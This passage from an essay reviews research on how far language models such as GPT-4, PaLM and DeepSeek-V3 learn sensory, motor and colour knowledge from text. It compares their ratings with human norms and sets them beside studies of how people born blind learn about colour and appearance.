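| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4, whose training data is disputed, accounted for all six sensory and motor successes: sight, touch, taste, interoception, and actions of the hand and head. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the two models the researchers classed as text-only, fell short on every sensory and motor scale.

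Finding no evidence of a shortfall doesn't prove that there is none, especially in a small sample. But the Glasgow scales had the largest samples, with 22,730 pairs of people for each scale, compared with 105 for each sensory scale and 196 for each motor scale. The contrast is more convincing because the models did better on the Glasgow scales even though a shortfall was easier to detect there.

Emotion is the clearest success for the text-only models. Both GPT-3.5 and PaLM did well on valence and arousal, though the standard for arousal is fairly low because people disagree about it. GPT-3.5 apparently learned from text how unpleasant grief is, but its ratings of interoception, or how strongly people feel things inside their bodies, were much less like people's. Barsalou's theory counts such inner states as part of an emotion concept, so a good score on valence addresses only part of his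 theory.

### Is movement really the hardest?

Xu and colleagues describe a steady decline, with models closest to people on non-sensorimotor features, further away on the senses, and furthest away on movement. Their representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives a less tidy picture. These are the average scores when they compared each model with one person at a time:

| Model | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
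|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| The two Google models | 0.35 and 0.27 | 0.14 and 0.01 | 0.14 and 0.03 |

The OpenAI models recovered sensory features almost as well as non-sensorimotor ones, but did much worse on motor features. The Google models already did much worse on sensory features, and were no worse on motor features than on sensory ones. Neither family therefore shows the steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features.

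The comparison with individual people also raises doubts about the ranking. The researchers measured each shortfall with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The shortfall averaged about 1.8 on the sensory scales and 1.1 on the motor scales for GPT-3.5, and about 3.9 and 1.7 for PaLM. Relative to the agreement between people, the text-only models were further behind on the senses than on movement. One likely reason is that people's motor ratings are noisier. For example, two people may reasonably disagree about how much they use their torso to experience a flower.

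The overall difference between non-sensorimotor and sensorimotor features seems solid, at least for these models. It remained when Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete the words were, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between concrete words like "flower" and abstract words like "justice".

### Colours, sounds and tastes

Other tasks suggest that models learn much more about the senses than these ratings imply. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar two sensations are. The people had seen or heard or tasted the real thing, while the models got a written specification, such as a tone's frequency or a colour's hex code, the six-character code that web pages use. The researchers averaged ten ratings from each model for each pair. These are the main correlations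 with people's judgements:

| What the model compared | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note. The score for consonants is better than it looks, because the averages from two groups of people correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

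The pitch results include a detail that a simple rule about high and low notes would miss. The distance between two notes in semitones, the smallest steps on a piano, is

*n* = 12 log₂(*f*₂ / *f*₁),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their frequencies. Notes at 440 and 880 hertz are therefore 12 semitones, or one octave, apart. Western listeners tend to hear such notes as more alike than notes 11 semitones apart, even though the latter are closer in frequency. The models' ratings rose at exactly 12 semitones too. When Marjieh and colleagues turned GPT-3's ratings into a map, the notes formed a spiral, with each turn covering one octave.

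The models can't have memorised the human answers for pitch or consonants, because the researchers collected those answers for this study. The models could have matched the frequencies to a memorised table of standard notes, so the researchers shifted every note at random by a tenth of a semitone. The correlations stayed high, at 0.86 for GPT-3 and 0.95 for GPT-4. A model could still have divided one frequency by the other and applied what it had read about octaves. GPT-4's explanations mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was twice the other. If GPT-4 reached its ratings this way, it learned which sounds people find similar from written music theory.

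For colour, the researchers also tested whether GPT-4 needed numeric colour codes. Its correlation with people fell only from 0.84 to 0.79 when they replaced each hex code with the nearest common colour name, and to 0.53 when they used words that people associated with the colour instead. Ordinary words therefore gave the model a good deal of useful information. It still had to know how the colour names relate to each other, which it could have learned from tables of colour codes.

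The language of the question also affected the answers. English speakers call both the sky and a navy uniform blue, but Russian has separate basic words, *goluboy* for light blue and *siniy* for dark blue. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both made this distinction when asked in Russian to name colours from their hex codes. GPT-4 did not perfectly imitate speakers of either language. In English it chose "turquoise" for 46 of 330 colours, while people chose it for 15. It also named colours less well when the researchers specified them in a notation less common on the web, which suggests it relied partly on having seen hex codes next to colour names.

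Older models provide cleaner evidence about text, because they had no pictures and no post-training. In *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025) tested how well word vectors could predict people's ratings of things' shape and brightness. The vectors came from BERT and from Word2Vec, an earlier system that gives each word one fixed vector. They predicted shape very well and brightness less well. Adding a hint such as "the brightness of charcoal" didn't help. Several studies reviewed in the paper found the same general pattern as Xu and colleagues, with social and causal features easier to predict from word vectors than sensory ones, though some sensory features, including shape, were predicted well.

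### Which colour is love?

Knowing how colours relate to each other is different from knowing which objects have which colours. Carter and colleagues describe one study in which word vectors reproduced much of the arrangement of colours in human vision, and another in which word vectors did badly at identifying which objects are yellow.

Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, tested this second kind of knowledge. They used 71 colours and 70 concepts, from carrots and socks to dusk, justice and "beside". People rated how strongly they associated a coloured square with a concept. GPT-4 rated all 4,970 combinations, with a hex code in place of the square.

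The average per-concept correlation between GPT-4 and people was 0.71. Averaging ten ratings for each combination raised it to 0.73. The correlation between two groups of people was 0.93. GPT-4's correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. It did well on "lion", "peach" and "love", but badly on "bird", "shoes" and "greed".

The researchers found that the difference depended mainly on how specific a concept's colours are. People associate carrots with a small range of oranges and love with a few colours, but birds come in almost any colour. People also agreed less with each other about concepts like "bird", so part of GPT-4's difficulty came from the task itself. Once the researchers accounted for specificity, it made no further difference whether a concept was concrete or abstract. This is informative because people can't see love, so they must learn its colours from other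 sources, such as valentines, songs and conversation, much of which leaves traces in text.

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a practical test, choosing colours for unlabelled bar charts based on ratings from a version of GPT-4 that could accept images. They asked 93 students to match the bars to concepts, and the students got 81% right. In an earlier experiment, other students got 66% right with colours chosen from human ratings. The model's estimates were clearly good enough to use, though this doesn't mean they capture human associations better than people's own ratings do.

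The researchers suggest that hex color codes in web pages are one source of this knowledge. A page about carrots may contain code for drawing one, including its exact shade of orange.

### Why pitch may be easier than the torso

The results for colour and pitch don't contradict Xu and colleagues, because the tasks test different knowledge. The colour task involves comparing two colours, while Xu and colleagues' task involves judging how much each sense or body part contributes to a concept such as habit, hoof or adviser. A model might know that scarlet is close to crimson and still misjudge how strongly people experience a habit by sight.

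Colours and pitches also belong to small, orderly systems. Three numbers specify a colour, so a learner that has worked out those numbers for each of 71 colours can compare all 2,485 possible pairs. No such system covers the use of the torso, so the learner has to work out each word more or less separately. For example, a learner that knows people use the torso a great deal when they swing can infer almost nothing about how much the word "hooves" involves the torso.

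Text contains far more explicit information about some sensations than others. Musicians, engineers and designers have given pitches, volumes and colours standard names and numbers, and written at length about how these relate. Marjieh and colleagues' three highest scores were for pitch, volume and colour. Taste and timbre have less precise vocabularies and scored lower, although noisier human judgements could also explain some of the difference.

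Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' trouble with movement, but their ratings can't distinguish between them. Writers may describe movements less often than sensations, in which case a different collection of texts might remove the problem. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, which would be a deeper limit on learning from language.

### Did pictures give GPT-4 its advantage?

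Xu and colleagues also asked whether training on images makes a model's concepts more humanlike. They reasoned that if images explain GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, the advantage should be largest on scales closely related to sight. They measured this relation by correlating people's ratings on each scale with their ratings of how strongly they experience the same things by sight. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability, 0.62 for concreteness and about 0.01 for taste.

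They then calculated how much GPT-4 had improved on each scale. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 is harder to achieve than one from 0.10 to 0.13, so they first transformed each correlation *r* with Fisher's formula:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

On concreteness, the rise from 0.71 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4 becomes a gain of 0.77. On valence, which has little to do with sight, the rise from 0.90 to 0.93 becomes a gain of 0.19. Across all 18 scales, a scale's relation to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains (*R*² = 0.70) and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

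The 70% means that GPT-4 tended to gain most on the scales related to sight, not that images caused 70% of the improvement. Any other likely difference between the two models, such as size, could have improved GPT-4's knowledge of concrete, visible things in particular. Comparing only one pair of models in each family on 18 scales can't separate these causes. The comparison between the Google models has a further weakness, because PaLM failed to return sensory ratings for nearly half the words.

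DeepSeek-V3, an open text model, did about as well as GPT-4, apparently without learning from pictures, since DeepSeek released its image-reading models separately as DeepSeek-VL. Xu and colleagues cite it in support of their main conclusion because it also had trouble with sensory and motor features, but its performance weakens their explanation of GPT-4's advantage. Gemini did learn from images and still fell short of human agreement on all 11 sensory and motor scales.

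DeepSeek-V3's result suggests that GPT-3.5 and PaLM are a poor guide to the limits of what models can learn from text. It doesn't show that images contributed nothing to GPT-4, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. DeepSeek-V3's more recent training text may also include descriptions written by models that had learned from pictures.

Marjieh and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their own data, attributing GPT-4's gains to richer training on text rather than to images. If images had caused the gains, GPT-4 should have improved most on colour. Instead, its correlation with human judgements exceeded the average of the other models by similar amounts for colour (0.15), pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14), and images are unlikely to explain better pitch judgements. Showing a version of GPT-4 the actual colours gave a correlation of 0.77, no better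 than giving it their names.

Two studies from 2026 used open models, which allow closer comparisons. In one, Mukherjee and colleagues compared text and vision versions of Qwen-3, each with 4 billion weights. The average correlation with people's colour associations was just under 0.4 for the text version and 0.50 for the vision version. The researchers attribute the higher correlation to the combination of text and images. However, the vision version was shown the colours during the test, while the text version got only hex codes, so the gain may have come from that visual input rather than from earlier training on pictures.

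In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) avoided this problem by comparing Llama 3.1 text models with the Llama 3.2 vision models built on them, giving both only text as input. The vision models answered more questions correctly, 77.5% against 68.0% for the smaller pair and 85.5% against 78.8% for the larger. Their lead was greatest on questions about concrete things, and the larger vision model's concreteness ratings were closer to people's.

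This would be the best evidence that pictures have an effect, but Meta said when it released the vision models that it had kept the language model's weights fixed while training the image components. If so, a vision model given no picture should answer almost exactly as the text model does, and the differences would need another explanation, perhaps in post-training or in how the researchers ran the models. A more convincing test would train the same model twice on the same text, once with pictures and once without, and question both in words.

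### Drying your feet with a shirt

Movement ratings record which body part a person uses. Knowing what a person can do with an object is a more practical kind of knowledge about action. Psychologists call these possible actions the object's affordances. For example, a chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant.

In 2000 Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson designed a test of affordances that methods based on word statistics should fail. In one of their 18 scenarios, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and, depending on the version, dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. Towels and drying often occur together in text. The researchers picked the two unusual options, the shirt and the glasses, so that latent semantic analysis rated them as equally unrelated to the rest of the scene. People found the shirt much more sensible than the glasses. Glenberg and Robertson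 concluded that readers use their experience of objects and bodies to work out whether an action is possible.

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can’t Account for Affordances*, repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and the original GPT-3, a base model. They measured how unexpected each object was by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model has learned that shirts can dry feet and glasses can't, "glasses" should have the higher surprisal.

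GPT-3 reliably distinguished possible from impossible actions, but BERT and RoBERTa did not. Jones and colleagues had new participants rate how sensible the sentences were, and kept the ratings from 123 of them. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in these ratings, while whether the action was possible explained 34%. After controlling for GPT-3's surprisal, whether the action was possible still greatly improved predictions of people's ratings.

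GPT-3's partial success is the more important result for judging what text can teach. Glenberg and Robertson chose the scenarios to defeat a learner that relies on which words go together, but GPT-3, a base model trained only on text, still distinguished usable objects from useless ones. Text therefore contains at least some information about affordances that latent semantic analysis did not capture.

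The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. An action can be sensible without being likely to appear in print, so GPT-3 might have given the shirt a low probability but still rated it sensible if asked. With only 18 scenarios, the test can also miss real differences. BERT and RoBERTa may therefore have learned more than the test detected.

Jones and colleagues describe an earlier study that reproduced the human preference for towels over shirts and shirts over glasses by adding people's perceptual ratings to word statistics. So the information missing from latent semantic analysis could well be perceptual. But GPT-3, which is much less capable than today's models, picked up some of that information from text alone. Testing current models would require new scenarios, because the wading example and its answer are now in published papers.

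### Ratings from newer models

Ratings from more recent models show uneven knowledge of action. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, asked four models from 2024 to rate, on 21 scales, 695 words that children learn early. The four were two text-only Llama 3.1 models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

All four models did well on body–object interaction, a rating of how easily a person can physically interact with a thing. Their ratings correlated with people's at above 0.82, about as well as for concreteness. Body–object interaction is close to the idea of an affordance, and the two Llama models had learned it without pictures. But the models did badly on the use of the head and torso. When the researchers grouped the scales by how well models matched people, four of the five body-part scales, all except the one for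 the hand and arm, were in the worst group for at least two models. The models seem to have learned from text that a peach is easy to handle and peace is not, but much less about which other parts of the body people associate with a word.

Arousal was also in the worst group, with correlations below 0.45, so the weak results weren't limited to the senses and movement. The low correlations for arousal may partly reflect which words were tested. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's estimates of arousal for German words correlated strongly with people's ratings.

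Hollander gave models the original Lancaster instructions in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models* and concluded that the models struggled. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) got similarly poor results from GPT-4o-mini in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* The model's RSA score was 0.19 for the senses and movement overall and 0.11 for movement alone. For sight, its correlation with people was −0.08.

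The result for sight may partly reflect the method. GPT-4o-mini can describe photographs, so it surely has some information about which things people can see. Hagihara and Miyazawa got a much better match on sight with the same version of the model, but they used different words and a different procedure. They gave the model all 695 words at once, while Wu and colleagues asked about one word and one scale at a time. A list may help a model use the scale consistently, because it can compare the words with each other.

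Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its overall score rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The improved model is no longer a test of what text alone can teach, because it has learned from human ratings. But those ratings did not include the test words, so to rate a new word such as "shouter", the model had to combine what it had learned about rating with what it already knew about shouting. Some of the original gap must therefore have come from how the model used its knowledge to answer.

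Another version of the model learned only from ratings of Dutch words on the six senses, but its score for movement on English words still rose from 0.11 to 0.35. The senses and movement overlap, since people usually handle what they touch, so part of this gain may come from a better general estimate of how physical a thing is. The remaining gap from human ratings suggests that the model either lacked some knowledge of movement or needed examples about movement to use that knowledge.

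It is less clear whether movement is still a problem for the most recent models. On the rating task in Chlapanis and colleagues' May 2026 study, larger models generally did better, and the best came fairly close to the human ceiling. But these results are averages over 14 scales, and only one, self-motion, concerned movement, so a model could do badly on it and still have a high average. The two Gemma models that the researchers examined in detail matched people's ratings fairly well on most kinds of scale, and the main exception was the senses.

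Researchers could test whether the ratings reflect what current models have learned about action by giving the models the Lancaster questions about all five parts of the body, in several wordings, along with new practical problems like Erik's, who dried his wet feet with a shirt. If a model can explain how to do that but gives odd ratings for the torso, the ratings are a poor measure of what it has learned.

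## Comparing models with people born blind

A language model can reproduce much of what people know about colour, but it has usually read far more than any person could. People born blind are a natural comparison because they have never seen a colour and learn about colour from an ordinary amount of language. If they know that orange is closer to red than to blue, then people can learn this without seeing colour and without reading as much as a model does.

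The language blind people grow up with seems ordinary in other ways too. *Comparing language input in homes of blind and sighted children*, which used daylong recordings, found that blind and sighted children hear equal amounts of "visual" speech. The only difference was that blind children heard slightly more talk about past, future and hypothetical events. Blind adults therefore probably did not have years of special lessons in what things look like.

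People born blind still differ from a text-only model because they can touch and smell things and ask questions about them. Their brains may also adapt to blindness. Ostarek and Bottini note that in people born blind, the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision in sighted people, responds to language, and that this may help them understand difficult sentences. Blind adults may therefore get more out of language than sighted adults do, so we can't treat them as sighted people with one source of information removed.

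### Marigolds, colour wheels and light

Philosophers asked about blindness and colour long before anyone ran experiments. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes John Locke's view that no amount of explanation would make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who had been told that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact, but might think "yellow" meant the way a marigold feels.

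Blind people can learn more about colour than Locke expected. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

In 1978 Gloria Marmor, a researcher at Princeton, studied how blind adults think about colour. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* calls her study one of the best early ones on the subject. In studies of this kind, people rate how similar pairs of colours are, and the researcher uses multidimensional scaling to place the colours on a map, with similar ones close together. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) reports that the ratings of some blind people in Marmor's study, and in a later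 one from 2018, gave a map that looks like the colour wheel. Another 2021 study found that some blind participants thought about colours almost exactly as sighted people did, while others differed a good deal.

Blind people also know about kinds of light. Kim and colleagues describe research in which blind and sighted adults drew the same distinctions between verbs. Both groups understood "flash" to mean intense, intermittent light and "glow" to mean faint, steady light.

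People who know an object's colour don't always use it when comparing objects. In another study that Kim and colleagues describe, blind and sighted people's judgements of how similar common objects are had a correlation above 0.88, but the blind participants were less likely to take colour into account, even if they could say that bananas are yellow.

### Sorting thirty animals

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how blind people learn what things look like. Blind people might remember what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey. If so, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to put into words. Or they might infer an animal's appearance from other things they know about it. Someone who has heard that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, even if nobody has described one to them. In that case, they should know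 most about the features that depend on the kind of animal.

The researchers tested 20 adults blind from birth, whom they met at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind, along with 20 sighted adults in the laboratory and another sighted group online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the proportion of each group who had put both in the same pile. They could then correlate the groups' tables of similarities, much as in representational similarity analysis.

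The researchers also measured how easy each feature was to describe. Sighted participants named their piles, and the researchers calculated Simpson's Diversity Index, which is higher when people use fewer words and agree on which ones.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
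| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Colour was by far the easiest feature to describe, but the two groups agreed on it least. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, among others. No blind participant sorted the animals by colour in a similar way.

The best evidence that blind participants infer what animals look like comes from their mistakes. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people picked the parrot, presumably because it lacks a long neck and long legs. Among blind people, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, a sensible guess about a mammal, but hardly any thought a bird had fur. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted people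 to say that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so in this case inference was more accurate than sight.

When blind participants sorted animals into piles by colour, their piles slightly followed biological relatedness, with a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for sighted people. They seem to have relied on the kind of animal when they didn't know its colour. Relatedness is a poor guide to colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

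Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people learn about appearance mainly by inference, and that language helps by telling them what kind of thing an animal is. They said they couldn't rule out Locke's explanation. A blind person who hears that a ball is round can connect the word to round things they have felt. Hearing that a polar bear is white only connects one word to another, which may make the fact harder to remember. Kim and colleagues also considered whether people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes, but knew of no evidence that they do.

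### The replies of 2019

The argument from colour depends on the assumption that what people can easily describe, they do describe. Two groups attacked the conclusion within months.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that Kim and colleagues had been too quick to reject language as a source. They took word vectors from programs that learn by predicting which words occur near each other, and measured the distances between the animals' names. These distances correlated significantly with how people had sorted the animals. The vectors contained much less information about colour, where blind and sighted people differed most, than about shape. They also distinguished fur, feathers, scales and skin well above chance, and reflected which animals are biologically related.

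Lewis and colleagues then tested words for light, such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle". Blind and sighted people's judgements of these words correlated at 0.90. Judgements based on word vectors correlated at 0.59 with those of sighted people and at 0.63 with those of blind people. Because the programs had no built-in ability to reason, Lewis and colleagues took this as evidence that the knowledge is available in patterns of word use. They added that even if blind people infer that an ostrich has feathers, they must first learn that it is a bird, and the vectors contain that information too.

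Kim, Elli and Bedny answered in *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019) that they had never meant to reject language, and that the disagreement was about how people learn from it. They pointed out that on every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors. The vectors did well on shape but not on texture, whereas blind people did well on both. The vectors also produced errors that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. They may have done well on shape by relying on taxonomy, because some of the shape words in the test, such as "fins" and "wings", practically name a class of animal.

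I find the reply convincing about those particular vectors, but it says little about text in general.

 A program that gives each word one fixed vector is a weak learner, and a stronger one might not put feathers on a goldfish.

### White elephants and pink panthers

In the other challenge, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) supplied the evidence that Kim and colleagues had lacked. They counted how often each of the 30 animals occurred with each colour in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the colour people mentioned most often was not the typical one. Elephants, for example, were described as white more often than grey. When somebody gave an animal a colour, it was the typical one only 25% of the time.

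This is not surprising, because people rarely state the obvious. It also removes the main objection to learning from descriptions. Blind people's knowledge of animal colours is inconsistent, as it should be if the descriptions they hear are inconsistent. Ostarek and colleagues also thought the appeal to inference was circular, because people have to learn from language which kind an animal belongs to before they can infer anything from its kind. In their view, blind people learn from descriptions and by inference together, and neither comes first.

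Kim, Elli and Bedny replied again in *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019), by examining what the subtitles were about. Many of the odd colours came from names and exceptions, such as the Pink Panther, the Red Lion Hotel and black sheep. A learner who only counted words would conclude that panthers are pink, but blind people don't make this mistake. They knew less about animal colours than sighted people, but were still more likely to name the typical colour than an untypical one. Kim and colleagues suggested that people interpret what they hear. A listener who hears "This crow is white" learns about one crow, and may infer that other crows are a different colour.

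By this point all three teams agreed that language teaches blind people about appearance, but they disagreed about how. Kim and colleagues denied that blind people learn by tracking which words occur together. Lewis and colleagues had argued that these patterns are a rich source of visual knowledge, and Ostarek and colleagues had used them to explain why blind people's knowledge of animal colours is inconsistent. Today's language models take the surrounding text into account instead of only counting pairs of words, so they can treat "Red Lion Hotel" differently from a sentence about lions.

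Model size seems to matter. Hauptman and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which frequency still led smaller language models to make errors, such as labeling bananas green. GPT-4 correctly labels aardvarks brown and axolotls pink, and it may get more such facts right than many blind people do. In one study that Hauptman and colleagues mention, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all of the sighted participants did.

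### How many colours does a fairy-tale book have?

Hauptman, Bedny and colleagues moved from animals to manufactured objects. Manufacturers choose an object's colours for a reason, so someone who understands the reason may be able to guess the colours. For example, bright pictures can help a fairy-tale book hold a child's attention, but they might distract the reader of an instruction manual.

The researchers made 30 pairs of objects with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or unhelpful for the other. One pair was a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Nineteen adults blind from birth, a comparison group of 19 sighted adults and a reference group of 40 other sighted adults estimated how many colours each of the 60 objects was likely to have. The researchers also put the questions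 to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text, although OpenAI's documents cast doubt on this.

Some people give higher numbers than others throughout, so the researchers put each person's estimates on a common scale before correlating them. They first compared each participant's 60 estimates with the reference group's average estimates and with GPT-4's. They then subtracted one object's estimate from the other's in each pair, averaged these differences within each group, and compared the groups.

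| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Blind people clearly know a lot about how colourful objects are, though sighted people agreed with each other significantly more than blind people did. Both groups gave objects like the fairy-tale book more colours than objects like the manual, by about the same amount, and so did GPT-4. The two groups also used colour words similarly, using blue, red and green more often for the colourful objects and black and white more often for the others.

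GPT-4's correlations with people were lower than people's correlations with the reference group. Averaging may explain some of this gap, because the reference was the mean of 40 people's answers, which smooths out unusual individual answers, and the paper doesn't mention averaging GPT-4's answers over several runs. But some of GPT-4's answers were strange. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its own average, while blind people's estimate was half a standard deviation above their average and sighted people's was below theirs.

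The differences within pairs are harder to interpret. The correlation of 0.23 comes from only 30 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.54, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 and sighted people have nothing in common. Still, GPT-4 seems to have been closer to blind people than to sighted people on this measure. Hauptman and colleagues took the overall pattern to mean that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. One could just as well stress what blind people and GPT-4 share, since sighted people can remember the books on their shelves, while blind people and perhaps GPT-4 have to rely on what others have said or written.

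### Makers' intentions or word statistics?

Hauptman and colleagues argue that blind people reach their estimates by thinking about what an object's maker wanted. They call this kind of knowledge an intuitive theory, meaning an everyday understanding of cause and effect. Unlike remembered facts, it also works for objects that nobody has described to them.

They offer two main pieces of evidence. First, a separate group of 20 sighted people rated how much having many colours helps each object do its job. These ratings correlated at 0.82 with blind people's estimates and at 0.84 with sighted people's. Second, blind people mentioned purposes when they explained their answers. One said that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention, whereas a sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful.

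Neither piece of evidence separates reasoning about intentions from learning which words go together. The raters could see, and may have judged that colours help a fairy-tale book partly because they knew such books are colourful. The correlation was just as high for sighted people, who could have answered from memory. Much of the correlation may come from the contrast between the two sets of 30 objects, which the researchers had chosen to differ in this way. A more direct test would be to check whether the pairs with the largest difference in helpfulness also have the largest difference in estimated colours, but the paper doesn't report one.

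The explanations are suggestive, but people often justify an answer after reaching it some other way. GPT-4 also explained its answers. It appealed to purpose when it wrote that colourful illustrations make stories more engaging, and it described the typical manual by referring to "most I've seen". If we wouldn't take that phrase as a report of how GPT-4 reached its estimate, we should be careful with the human explanations too.

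Invented objects provide better evidence, because nobody can have memorised their colours. In a 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and two colleagues, which Jill Rosen described in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But the two groups made similar inferences about the colours of both real and invented objects. For instance, both judged that two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour is part of how it works.

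This rules out memory for stated facts, but a learner could still extend patterns of word use to a new case. To distinguish this from reasoning about purpose, a researcher could describe objects whose purpose conflicts with the usual associations. For example, the researcher could describe sweets made for an experiment in which participants must not be able to guess the flavour by looking. Someone who thinks about the maker's intentions will say the sweets should all be one colour, while a learner that relies on what people usually write about sweets will say they should be several colours.

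Today's leading models would probably also say one. The test would still be useful, but that result would show that "inference" and "word statistics" answer different questions, since word statistics are a source of information and inference is something a learner can do with it. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, that simpler models can contain reliable inferential knowledge without any explicit mechanism for inference. If Lupyan and colleagues are right that predicting text well means learning the structure behind it, a model might learn from text alone that makers choose colours for a purpose. Hauptman and colleagues leave this open, noting that GPT-4 might equally be relying on its enormous memory.

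### Why blue is cold

Some knowledge about colour has little to do with purposes. For example, most people consider red hot and blue cold, including many people born blind. van Paridon and colleagues studied where these associations come from, using another team's ratings from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people. Each person had placed nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry.

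The researchers trained word vectors on several collections of text and used nearly the same method as Grand and colleagues' semantic projection. For the temperature of blue, they calculated

cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**),

which is higher the more closely the vector for "blue" points from "cold" towards "hot". They then tested how well these scores predicted people's ratings. With vectors trained on fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's.

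Van Paridon and colleagues found that fiction gave better predictions than any other text they tried, including a collection of web pages about ten times as large. They suggest that novels are full of expressions in which people turn blue with cold, green with jealousy or red with anger. A blind reader might therefore learn more about colour from a shelf of novels than from a much longer run of radio interviews.

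However, in a further experiment with 100 sighted students, those who read more fiction were no closer to the fiction-based scores than those who read less. The students may have been too similar in background for any difference to show, or fiction may record these associations especially well without being where people learn them.

Another of their experiments is relevant to how researchers question language models. They asked 30 sighted students for their own associations and for those they expected other people to have. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98. For this kind of question, asking about people in general instead of "you" seems to make almost no difference, at least for sighted people.

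The most informative experiment removed sentences from the fiction and retrained the vectors, much like the controlled rearing of language models. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives, such as "the fire was red hot", made no meaningful difference, so the association between red and hot must have come from other sentences.

To find out which ones, the researchers asked another 100 students to name things that fit both a colour and an adjective, such as something red and fast. At least two students named each of 242 words. When the researchers deleted every sentence containing these words, the vectors predicted people's ratings much less well. So the vectors seem to link colours with adjectives indirectly, through words for particular things. If novels connect snow with white in some sentences and with cold in others, a learner can connect white with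 cold without reading the two words together.

The effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The 242 everyday words probably occur in a great many sentences, and the paper doesn't report deleting an equal number of sentences at random, so some of the effect could come from having less text. The result is also compatible with blind people inferring such associations. A blind person who has been told that snow is white, and who has probably felt that it is cold, can work out why white seems a cold colour by drawing on experience of touch that word vectors lack.

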